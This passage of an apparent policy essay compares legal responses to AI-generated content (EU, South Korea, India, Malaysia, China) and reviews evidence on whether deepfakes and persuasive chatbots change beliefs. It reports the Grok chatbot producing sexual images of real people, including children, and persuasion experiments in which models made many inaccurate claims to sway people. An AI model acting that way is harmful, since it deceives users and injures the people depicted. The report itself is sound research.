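The main objection to openness is that the argument for "more speech" assumes speech takes some effort. AI can now produce claims with almost no effort, while checking them still takes time. Emilio Ferrara's *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) warns that societies may reasonably stop believing digital evidence at all, and that verification will become a privilege.

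Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models one version of the problem for academic papers, and the reasoning carries over to news. A reader uses the author's reputation to estimate the probability *ρ* that an item is correct. Using a correct item brings a gain *V*, using a wrong one does damage *D*, and checking costs *c*. Checking beats ignoring the item when *ρV* > *c*, and beats trusting it when (1 − *ρ*)*D* > *c*. With *V* = 1 and *D* = 2, readers check when *ρ* is between *c* and 1 − *c*/2.

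| Cost of checking | Ignore if reputation is | Check if it is | Trust if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| 0.5 | below 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.75 | above 0.75 |
| 0.67 | below 0.67 | never | above 0.67 |

As writing takes less effort, more items compete for the same hours of attention, so readers have less time to check each one. They ignore unknown authors and scrutinize famous ones less. In the limit, people decide what to believe by reputation alone, and Mill's lone dissenter may publish freely and still reach nobody. The process reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking proportionally faster than the effort of writing.

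Defenders of openness reply that people never see most AI-generated content, because they see what platforms rank highly and what they already trust. French data in an earlier version of *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2017) support this. The paper estimated that original reporting made up about a third of the content but 57.8% of what people consumed. The Reuters Institute found overall trust in news at 37%, the lowest since it began asking in 2015, but trust in the most widely used news brands is holding up better.

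Good ranking also makes limited checking capacity go further. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) models someone who can skim *K* items with little effort but investigate only *B* of them. Skimming adds a gain that grows roughly with √(*J* × *K* × *B*), where *J* measures how informative the skimming is. Skimming four times as many items can double this gain, but if fakes become so plausible that *J* falls to a quarter, the gain returns to its original size.

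Ranking works well against junk, but less well against a forgery that a trusted outlet repeats. It also leaves a few companies in charge of the ranking, and newcomers struggle to get past them.

Kuhle shows that a filter meant to keep out AI-generated content can make a chatbot less accurate. Suppose a chatbot reports the majority view of 1,000 articles on a yes-or-no question. Careful authors are right 80% of the time, independently of one another, and the rest copy one AI's answer. Even when that AI is wrong, the majority is right as long as copies make up less than 37.5% of the articles. If a gatekeeper admits every article that agrees with the AI but only half of those that disagree, the limit drops to about 17%. If it admits fewer than a quarter of the dissenting articles, the chatbot repeats the AI's error even when nobody has copied it. Kuhle's gatekeeper is an AI referee, but a censor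 who screens for agreement would have the same effect. The best policy in the model is to let the chatbot read everything, which is close to what Mill recommended, but even that fails when the AI is wrong and copies exceed 37.5% of the articles.

### Markets and institutions

Openness can mean that the state stays out and lets competition separate true claims from false ones. Gentzkow and Shapiro lean towards this view. They accept that commercial outlets may supply too little serious news, but doubt that subsidising more of it helps if few people watch it, and they expect only limited gains from government efforts to promote competition.

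Most defenders of openness oppose a censor but support independent courts, public broadcasters, fact-checkers and schools that teach people how to judge a source. Rice credits Taiwan's handling of election disinformation to institutions acting quickly among people who were already digitally literate. In *AI-driven disinformation* (2025), Romanishyn, Malytska and Goncharuk also call for civic education, because fakes can spread widely before fact-checkers respond. Experts surveyed for *The Verification Crisis* (2026) wanted tools that show where an item came from and whether a person made it, rather than AI as an "arbiter of truth".

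If one of the ten outlets is a public broadcaster that has 40% of the audience and falls for the forgery with probability 0.05, the average share fooled drops from 30% to 20%, and the chance that everyone is fooled falls to about one in a million. The 40% is the BBC's share of the British news traffic that Carragher and Carley could assign to an owner. If the other nine outlets copy the broadcaster 20% of the time, the chance that everyone is fooled is 0.01, compared with 0.06 when they copied an ordinary outlet. Outlets will copy somebody, so it helps a great deal if the outlet they copy is careful. Unlike a national filter, the broadcaster also leaves the other nine free to contradict it.

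The gain depends on people trusting the broadcaster. Across 26 countries with significant public service media, the Reuters Institute found that 37% of people thought public service news had a positive effect on their country and 22% a negative one. Opinion was more mixed in polarised countries, and in the United States, Germany, Spain and Britain it differed sharply between left and right. If half the public avoids the most careful outlet for political reasons, the average moves back towards 30%.

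## The case for binding legal duties and platform licences

A careful broadcaster helps only the people who choose to watch it, but most people who go online use the same few large platforms. Supporters of the third position want the law to regulate these platforms and the companies that supply AI tools. The state would set rules for how their systems work but would not decide which statements are true.

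### Risk duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most developed law of this kind. Its heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires each company to assess the serious risks its service creates, every year and before launching a feature that could greatly change those risks. They include illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, elections and public debate, and harm to children or to people's health. Article 35 requires the company to reduce these risks, for example by changing its recommendation system or labelling deepfakes. Independent auditors check compliance, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

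Suppose cloned voices of candidates spread on a video app a month before an election. Under Articles 34 and 35, the Commission can ask whether the company foresaw the problem, how fast its reviewers answer reports, and whether its ranking system shows the clips to more people than ordinary posts, but it cannot order the deletion of a particular clip. If the ranking is at fault, changing it affects every such clip, including those nobody has reported.

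### Marks and labels

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides responsibility for synthetic content between the providers and deployers of AI systems, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Providers, the companies that build and sell the systems, must put machine-readable marks in the audio, images, video and text their systems generate. Deployers, the people or organisations that use the systems professionally, must visibly label deepfakes and some text. Either can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

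The labelling duty is narrower than it sounds. Under the Commission's guidelines, an AI-altered picture of two real footballers outside what looks like a stadium needs a label, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not, because nobody would believe it. Text needs a label only if it informs the public about a matter of public interest and nobody with relevant expertise has reviewed it. A clinic that published a chatbot's translation of its vaccination leaflet without checking it would have to label it, unless a qualified person had reviewed the substance and the clinic took editorial responsibility. The duty covers only professional use, so a private citizen who posts a cloned voice as a prank has no duty under Article 50 to label it.

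A voluntary code fills in the technical detail. Under it, providers normally combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, watermark text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), and offer a free detection tool. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the providers that have signed.

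In July 2026 the EU postponed parts of the AI Act, but very little of Article 50. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), most rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, now start in December 2027 or August 2028. Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. Only providers whose generators were already on the market got more time, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also banned, from the same date, AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

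South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer AI products and services to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, mark what it produces, and give a clear notice when the output is hard to tell from reality. The largest foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won (around $20,000), which a large company could treat as a small running cost, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

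India chose a harsher design. Its rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cover audio and images but not plain text. Platforms with more than five million registered users must ask people whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the upload if it is. A platform that knowingly lets violations through can lose its legal immunity for what users post. The same rules cut the time platforms have to obey a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three. That leaves little time to find the post, take legal advice and decide whether to object, so a company will usually delete the post first. India's labelling duty belongs to the rule-bound model, but the three-hour limit makes government removal orders harder to resist.

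| | European Union (Article 50) | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries the duty | Makers of AI systems, and professional users | Companies offering AI services | Platforms and tools that host or create synthetic media |
| What they must do | Embed marks; label deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text | Notify users and mark output | Label, embed data, and check users' declarations |
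| Main sanction | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period | Loss of immunity for users' posts |

### What a licence adds

Each of these laws depends on the regulator being able to reach the company. Malaysia tried to ensure this through licensing. From January 2025 it required social media and messaging services with at least eight million users in the country to hold a class licence, a permit with the same conditions for every holder. TikTok, WeChat and Telegram obtained one that year, while Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube kept operating without one. X said it had fewer than eight million Malaysian users, and the national regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), said it was checking the claim (The Star, *Elon Musk's X, Google yet to apply*, 2025).

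A 2025 amendment then allowed a minister to declare that a class of companies counts as licensed even if they have not applied, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *MCMC's announcement* (2025). Since 1 January 2026 the declaration has covered WhatsApp, Telegram, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

A licence of this kind creates a liable party, because a foreign company has to appoint a local representative whom the regulator can contact. It can also force disclosure. Malaysia's Online Safety Act, which took effect on the same day, requires licensed platforms to write an online safety plan, offer a reporting channel and reduce users' exposure to harmful content. *Can Malaysia's new online safety rules change platform behaviour?* (2026), by the Malaysian reform group Aliran, describes two further codes, on risk reduction and child protection, in force since June.

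The remaining job is to threaten exit. A company will comply if compliance costs less than it expects to lose by refusing. Let *c* be the cost of complying, *F* the fine and *q* the chance of having to pay it. Let *L* be the profit the company would lose if the state shut it out, and *r* the chance of that happening. The company complies when

*c* < *q* × *F* + *r* × *L*

The maximum penalty for breaching the main duties of the Online Safety Act is RM10 million, about $2.5 million. Suppose compliance would cost a platform RM40 million, it has an even chance of paying the full fine, and it earns RM200 million in Malaysia. If it faces no risk of exclusion, it expects to lose only RM5 million by refusing, so it refuses. It complies once the chance of exclusion passes 17.5%. Its decision in this example therefore depends much less on the fine than on whether the government would cut off an app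 that millions of voters use. Wong (2025), in *MCMC*, reported on the technology site SoyaCincau that the government had earlier promised not to block unlicensed platforms, which may be one reason so few applied.

Even licensed platforms can be slow to comply. The Star's *Malaysia was confident in its social media ban* (2026) reports that officials told them to check children's ages against government documents, but the companies resisted, apparently over privacy. Children were still on TikTok in August.

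### The Grok dispute

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could use its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of resulting child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Malaysia restricted access to Grok in January, and the MCMC announced legal action against X and its sister company xAI, which makes the chatbot. Malaysia restored access later that month, after X added safeguards.

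X still maintained that it had fewer than eight million Malaysian users, the minimum for mandatory licensing, so the new rules did not cover the platform at the centre of the scandal. Wong (2026), in *Malaysia to review minimum user threshold for mandatory social media licensing*, reported on 16 January that the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, had put the threshold under review without setting a new one. A week later, Rahmat Lim (2026), in *Online safety in Malaysia*, expected a lower threshold that would probably cover X. Eight million is nearly a quarter of Malaysia's population, whereas the DSA's threshold is a tenth of the EU's. A tenth of Malaysia's population would be about 3.5 million.

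Malaysia could also block Grok even though X had no licence to revoke, because the state controlled local internet providers. The licence would have added a duty on X to plan for the harm before it happened.

The DSA already imposed that duty on X. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission said it would examine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them to the platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). It had sent X questions about Grok the previous September, and the investigation was still open in early December 2026. Malaysia got a change within weeks by blocking first, while the EU has spent more than ten months collecting evidence that a court may one day have to weigh. The Malaysian response was clearly better for victims, but a government that wanted to silence a critical chatbot could move just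 as fast.

### China's filing system

China checks generative AI services before they launch. Rules in force since August 2023 cover services that are open to the public in China and could influence opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to include most chatbots. The developer first assesses the model's safety, then files the results and supporting documents with the provincial branch of the CAC, which passes them to the national office. A company that builds an app on another developer's filed model goes through a lighter process called registration. In both cases the app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses.

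App stores provide a second check. Since September 2025 they have had to ask whether a new app generates content with AI and, if so, check its labelling documents. This shifts some enforcement to companies with a strong interest in obeying. Apple removed dozens of AI apps from its Chinese store in August 2023, shortly before the filing rules began. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports tougher enforcement this year, driven partly by the labelling rules.

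Malaysia licenses the platforms where people see content, whereas China checks both the platforms and the AI tools that generate the content. Grok could not lawfully have opened to the Chinese public without a filing. A filing system can therefore prevent a harm that Malaysia and the EU dealt with afterwards, provided the official reviewing the file thinks to test for it.

### Where licences leak

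Downloadable models are the largest gap in a duty to mark AI-generated content. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with a suitable computer can run it and delete the step that adds the mark. The developer can quickly fix the version on its own website but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The EU's July 2026 regulation takes this into account. It treats providers that keep control of their systems, for example by offering them through a website, as able to follow up reports of misuse. For other providers, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how they release the system, including as open source.

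Rules are also hard to enforce across borders. China's filing rules exempt services that are not offered to the public in China, so a Chinese company can sell an unfiled video generator abroad, and the clips can end up back in China. The EU claims authority over foreign systems whose output people use in Europe, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or money there. A virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country, lets users get around blocks by local internet providers, so people in China can use one to reach unfiled chatbots.

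The licensing threshold exempts small platforms by design, so a group that loses its audience on a licensed service can move to one with two million users and start again.

How much unlicensed tools undermine these rules depends on where people see the forgeries. Suppose half of all forgeries come from unlicensed tools, but licensed platforms account for 90% of viewing. A duty on toolmakers to mark content would miss half the forgeries, and probably nearly all the deceptive ones, because forgers pick tools that leave no mark. A duty on platforms would still cover 90% of viewing. Unlicensed tools therefore weaken rules for toolmakers far more than rules for large platforms, if the platforms can recognise unmarked fakes. Private messaging is harder, because a licensed company may be unable to read the fakes it carries.

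### Censorship by licence

Critics object that a regulator can use the same licence to remove political speech, because the local representative, the reporting channel and the threat of exclusion work equally well whatever the regulator wants removed. From January to 27 October 2026, the MCMC asked platforms to remove 47,412 posts that it classed as cyberbullying, 81% of them on TikTok, according to The Star's *Over 47,000 cyberbullying posts flagged by MCMC in 2027* (2026), whose headline misprints the year. All of them may have been bullying, but outsiders cannot tell from the total. The Online Safety Act's list of harmful content also includes material that may promote hostility among the public or disturb public tranquillity, which could cover much angry political argument.

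Defenders point to the Act's procedure. When a platform upholds a report of ordinary harmful content, it must hide the post within four hours and keep it hidden for 24 hours while it reviews it further. It must then permanently remove or restore the post within fixed deadlines. Anyone aggrieved by an MCMC decision can appeal to a new Online Safety Appeal Tribunal. These are real safeguards, but they encourage deletion, because a platform that misses a deadline risks a fine of up to RM1 million, whereas one that wrongly judges a post to be harmful initially faces only an inquiry from the user, which it answers itself.

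American officials make the same charge against the DSA. The first fine under that law, €120 million against X in December 2025, gives them little support. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, reports that it was for transparency breaches involving paid blue checkmarks that misled users, an advertising archive that outsiders could barely use, and researchers' access to data. None of the breaches involved hosting an opinion. However, Article 34 mentions public debate, and a future Commission could use that provision to pressure platforms without naming a post.

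### Who can afford the rules

Licences may also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Suppose compliance costs €5 million a year regardless of a platform's size. A service with 50 million users would pay €0.10 per user, while a newcomer with one million would pay €5. Large companies can complain about regulation and still gain from it. Meta signed the EU's labelling code while warning that too many labels would end up "overwhelming people", as PPC Land (2026) reported, and Google signed with a similar warning about complexity.

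Lawmakers usually try to protect small firms with exemptions or lighter penalties. The DSA reserves its heaviest duties for very large platforms, and the AI Act sets lower maximum fines for small firms. About half the signatories of the EU code are small or recently established. But exemptions that protect newcomers also leave smaller platforms outside the rules, as Malaysia found with X. One solution is to vary broad duties by company size but apply narrow bans to every company. The EU's December ban on sexual deepfakes applies to a two-person company as well as to Google, and few people would object that it holds back competition.

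### Testing a duty that has no number

Legislators rarely say how much risk is acceptable, and companies write the first risk assessment. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. If a company can choose what to assess, a regulator may spend its first year arguing about what the assessment should cover.

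Regulators have begun to challenge platforms' assessments of their own services. The Commission called Meta's assessment of under-13s on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary", according to the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026). It also fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million after finding that its assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining Temu's own service. These cases show that a regulator can punish a poor assessment, but they do not give the public a way to tell whether the platform became safer.

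A numerical target could. Suppose the law said that unlabelled deceptive fakes may account for no more than one view in 1,000. An auditor could draw views at random, and if 3,000 contained no such fake, she could be 95% confident that the platform met the target:

(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05

If her checks miss a fifth of fakes, she needs about 3,750 views. If they also wrongly flag 1% of genuine clips, they will produce around 37 false alarms, few enough for people to examine by hand. The sampling costs little, but it is harder to agree on what counts as deceptive and to get the data, which is why the DSA's rules on researcher access matter more than they seem to. The law would also need to limit how many genuine posts are wrongly removed, or a platform could meet the target by deleting anything doubtful.

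China's national standard for generative AI already requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should. This duty is far easier to test than anything in the DSA. But it is not politically neutral, because someone still has to write the questions, and the standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes inciting people to subvert state power.

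### What keeps a licence within rules

A rule-bound licence differs from a political one in three ways. Its criteria are public and specific enough for a company to know in advance whether it meets them, a company or user can appeal, and the final judge does not answer to the government that made the decision.

| | European Union | Malaysia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Duties in law; regulators publish their decisions | Duties and deadlines in law, with a broad list of harmful content | Published rules and test standard, with political content among the tests |
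| Appeal | Access to the case file, then EU courts | Online Safety Appeal Tribunal | Review by the administration, or a lawsuit |
| Independence of the final judge | Courts can overrule the Commission | The tribunal is new and has little record | The Communist Party leads the courts |

Publishing the rules is not enough, since China already publishes many. Clear terms matter more, because a company that has to guess what a rule means will delete more than the law requires. A company can check whether a file carries a watermark, for example, but it can only guess what an official will think disturbs public tranquillity.

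The EU's system has its own weakness because the Commission investigates, decides and fines, and politicians lead it. The July 2026 amendments give the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, similar powers over some AI systems, with matching limits. The Office must publish its decisions and let companies see the evidence in its file, subject to confidentiality, and the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or raise its fines. X is using the equivalent right to court review under the DSA. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X has asked the EU's General Court to annul its €120 million fine, with support from the US Justice Department. X has also given the Commission a compliance plan, which the Commission approved in July, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

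If a regulator sometimes loses, that is a good sign that the court or tribunal reviewing its decisions is independent. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting the fees that Meta and TikTok pay for DSA supervision, because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure. The fees were small relative to either company's revenue, but the ruling showed that a platform can defeat its regulator and keep operating. Malaysia's tribunal has not yet faced this test in a politically sensitive case.

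## Does synthetic content change what people believe?

Fines, licences and censorship all have drawbacks, and they are justified only if synthetic content does harm that other content would not have done. Several researchers doubt that synthetic content changes what many people believe. If they are right, the choice between controlled, open and rule-bound environments matters less than people on all sides of the debate think.

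### The case that supply was never the bottleneck

Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that AI-generated content was unlikely to have much effect on what people believe. False stories were already plentiful and free before AI, they argued, yet the average internet user read very few of them, and a small, very active minority read most of them. Everyone had the same access to these stories, but the people in this minority had low trust in institutions or were strongly partisan. Attention is also limited, so a thousand extra false articles mostly compete with the false articles already online.

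They expected better fakes to make little difference either. Forgers have had Photoshop for decades, and most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, where they would never see the improved fakes. AI can also help honest journalists. They wrote that AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to shift the balance between them.

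Simple arithmetic gives numbers of that size. If five of every 100 stories people read are misleading, those five need a 19-fold advantage to match the other 95. If only one is misleading, it needs a 99-fold advantage. But matching the other stories is a very demanding standard. An advantage of about 3.4-fold would raise misleading stories from 5% of reading to 15%, which most people would call a serious problem.

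Simon, Altay and Mercier limited their claim to wealthy democracies with competitive media, and said they could not rule out larger effects elsewhere. In a footnote, they also set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots could befriend people at scale and then feed them misinformation.

### Counting fakes in the 2024 elections

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a group of scientists based in Zürich, collected media reports from all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Its report, *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), lists 215 incidents, an average of about four per country, and four-fifths of the countries had at least one. The list covers every reported political use of generative AI, including voter targeting, not only deepfakes. Candidates and parties were behind 25% of the incidents and foreign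 actors behind 20%, while 46% had no known source.

The panel also reports that 69% of the incidents had been described as harmful to the election, but nobody measured whether voters changed their minds.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) read every case in a database kept by the magazine *WIRED* and found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. AI presenters helped Venezuelan journalists keep reporting true, critical news without exposing themselves to government reprisals.

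Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, in each of the 39 deceptive cases, the same fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. Crude edits also outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one in the United States and by more than 20 to one in Bangladesh. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that misinformation works mainly on people who already agree with its message and who don't need it to look polished.

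AI-generated election content also had low reach. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) summarises research that found only 27 viral AI items across the British, French and EU elections, and that one Briton in 20 recognised any of the most-shared political deepfakes. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay still considered fears about AI's effect on elections overblown.

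These counts support the sceptics, with reservations. Databases built from news reports miss whatever circulates in private messages and any fakes good enough that no journalist noticed them. PetaPixel also named poor quality as a main reason AI images had little effect, but that reason no longer holds. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which people rated deepfakes at least as credible as real videos, and the deepfakes changed opinions just as much.

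### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns then spent heavily on AI-made ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 such ads by May 2026. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 by early September, and Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) quoted the project's October count of 220. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the final total at $187 million, over 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads.

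The Democrat James Talarico, who was running for the Senate in Texas, was among the main targets of AI-generated political ads. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an ad by the Republicans' Senate campaign committee in which a computer-altered Talarico appears to call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, in footage he never filmed. He won the seat, and his party did well generally. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) cites Republican strategists who say campaigns are still learning how to use AI. A year earlier, Zohran Mamdani had become mayor of New York after his opponent Andrew Cuomo briefly posted a deepfake ad against him, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025).

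Election results are weak evidence about persuasion, though. Talarico might have won by more without the ads. One party bought nearly all of them in a year when voters were turning against it, so they could have helped its candidates a little without preventing defeat. The safest reading is that the effect was too small to outweigh the national mood. Most of the ads also had known sponsors, and people discount attacks from a rival campaign. A fake with no visible sponsor might be more persuasive.

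Foreign operations came closer to that. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI images and video exaggerating their military strength during the recent conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a subtler Iranian effort that OpenAI stopped in the autumn. Operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false stories, and some legitimate small and medium-sized outlets published them. This gets around the main obstacle sceptics point to, because a reader who would never visit a propaganda site may well trust the local paper.

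That is the best field evidence on AI personas so far. It shows that editors can be fooled, but not how many readers believed the stories. It is also unknown how many viewers believed the Iranian war videos, and no one has yet measured how a large coordinated network of AI accounts affects opinion outside a laboratory.

### What happens when people argue with an AI

Experiments measure belief directly, and their results support the sceptics much less. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

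On average, people who had a persuasive conversation with an AI ended up 9.4 points closer to its position than the control group. GPT-4o was 41% (2.9 points) more persuasive in dialogue than in a 200-word message, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which supports the sceptics. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

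The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With that instruction, the share of accurate claims made by the newer version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining every technique that increased persuasion would produce a shift of 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average system.

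Falsehood did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. So the trade-off comes from the number of claims, and a model that has to produce 22 claims in ten minutes gets more of them wrong.

A small open model became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o after extra training to choose persuasive replies. Anyone with modest computing power could do the same without being constrained by any company's safeguards or any country's licensing rules.

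In a second set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The data cover 18,978 conversations. The shifts below are measured against a non-political chat.

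| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after training against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI with no limits | about 13 |

Speed explains most of the gap. The AI made around 37 checkable claims per conversation, but around 12 when the researchers slowed it down. People could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with people's sense that the persuader had made things up.

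The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen by about six-sevenths, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Any lasting effect from one conversation of about 14 minutes is still remarkable.

### How much depends on reach

A large effect on each person can still be a small effect on a country. A rough estimate for the average change in opinion is

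average change = share of people reached × immediate effect × fraction that remains

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If all of those chatbots had argued for the same side as hard as they could, the average shift across all adults would have been 0.08 × 12.9, or about 1 point, at first and about 0.15 points some months later. These estimates measure agreement with a policy, not vote share, and real chatbots were mostly answering factual questions such as when the election was. But the 8% can grow quickly. If 60% of adults got political information this way and the companies or governments behind the models leaned in one direction, the estimated initial shift would rise to nearly 8 points.

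The effect of repeated conversations is also unknown. The formula assumes one conversation, but people who talk to the same assistant every week might have the effect renewed before it fades. Hackenburg and colleagues say the real consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. They also doubt that many people would sit through a 14-minute political argument if nobody paid them.

### Volume is not exposure

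Defenders of openness expect ranking to hide most AI-generated content, and some evidence supports this for articles. The agency Graphite reports that AI-written articles, about half of all new ones by its count, largely do not appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers. It suspects that they also get less traffic than human-written articles, but it did not measure this. Its researchers think the AI share stopped growing because publishers noticed that these articles did poorly in search.

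Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* gives the best available figures on what people see on social media. In October 2025, Science Feedback and its partners sampled posts on six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. The more people had seen a post, the more likely it was to be selected. Professional fact-checkers then judged the posts. The last column below is the approximate product of the two before it.

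| Platform | False or misleading | Share of those with AI images or video | False or misleading and AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 24% | 6% |
| Facebook | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| YouTube | 12% | 19% | 2.3% |
| X | 11% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 8% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1% | none found | none found |

The sample contains only posts about public matters such as health, the war in Ukraine and national politics. Someone who watches cooking videos will see far fewer falsehoods, which may be why these figures seem so at odds with the sceptics' claim that the average person consumes very little misinformation. Even so, about one in 17 TikTok posts on these subjects was both misleading and partly AI-made, a share that is hard to dismiss as negligible. Most misleading posts on every platform contained no AI images or video.

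More than half of the AI-made misinformation on TikTok and YouTube concerned health, and some of it impersonated real doctors or showed invented ones. The sceptics' argument from demand is weakest for health claims, because few people have loyalties that would protect them from a false claim about a medicine in the way that firm political loyalties protect voters from an ad. A patient who believes a fake doctor for one week may stop taking a drug in that time.

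### Doubting what is real

Synthetic content can also do damage without fooling anyone. If people know that recordings are easy to fake, a guilty politician can dismiss a genuine one as fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend.

Take a recording that appears to show a politician accepting a bribe. Let *g* be the share of politicians who take bribes, *r* the chance that someone records a guilty one, and *f* the chance that someone fakes a recording of an innocent one. Leaving aside fakes of the guilty, a viewer who sees the recording should believe it with probability

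(*g* × *r*) / (*g* × *r* + (1 − *g*) × *f*)

With *g* and *r* both at 0.1 and fakes very rare, at *f* = 0.001, a viewer should be 92% confident that the recording is genuine. If *f* rises to 0.05, that confidence drops to 18%, even though the recording is just as genuine and the viewer has reasoned correctly. Because the drop depends on how common viewers think fakes are, alarming news coverage can have the same effect as real fakes.

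In a Marist poll quoted in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. According to PetaPixel's summary of the 2024 research, social media users mistook real photos for AI-generated ones more often than the reverse. After the midterms, experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) said the real harm may have been deeper divisions and lost trust.

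There is less evidence that liars benefit. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite experiments by Schiff and colleagues, in which Americans saw reports of political scandals and then the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The denial won back some support when the scandal was reported in text, but not when people saw it on video. The experiments were run before convincing AI video was common, so denying video evidence may work better now. Simon, Altay and Mercier think that partisanship and prior trust in the speaker decide whether a denial works, and point out that Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape long before today's AI generators existed.

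### Do labels help?

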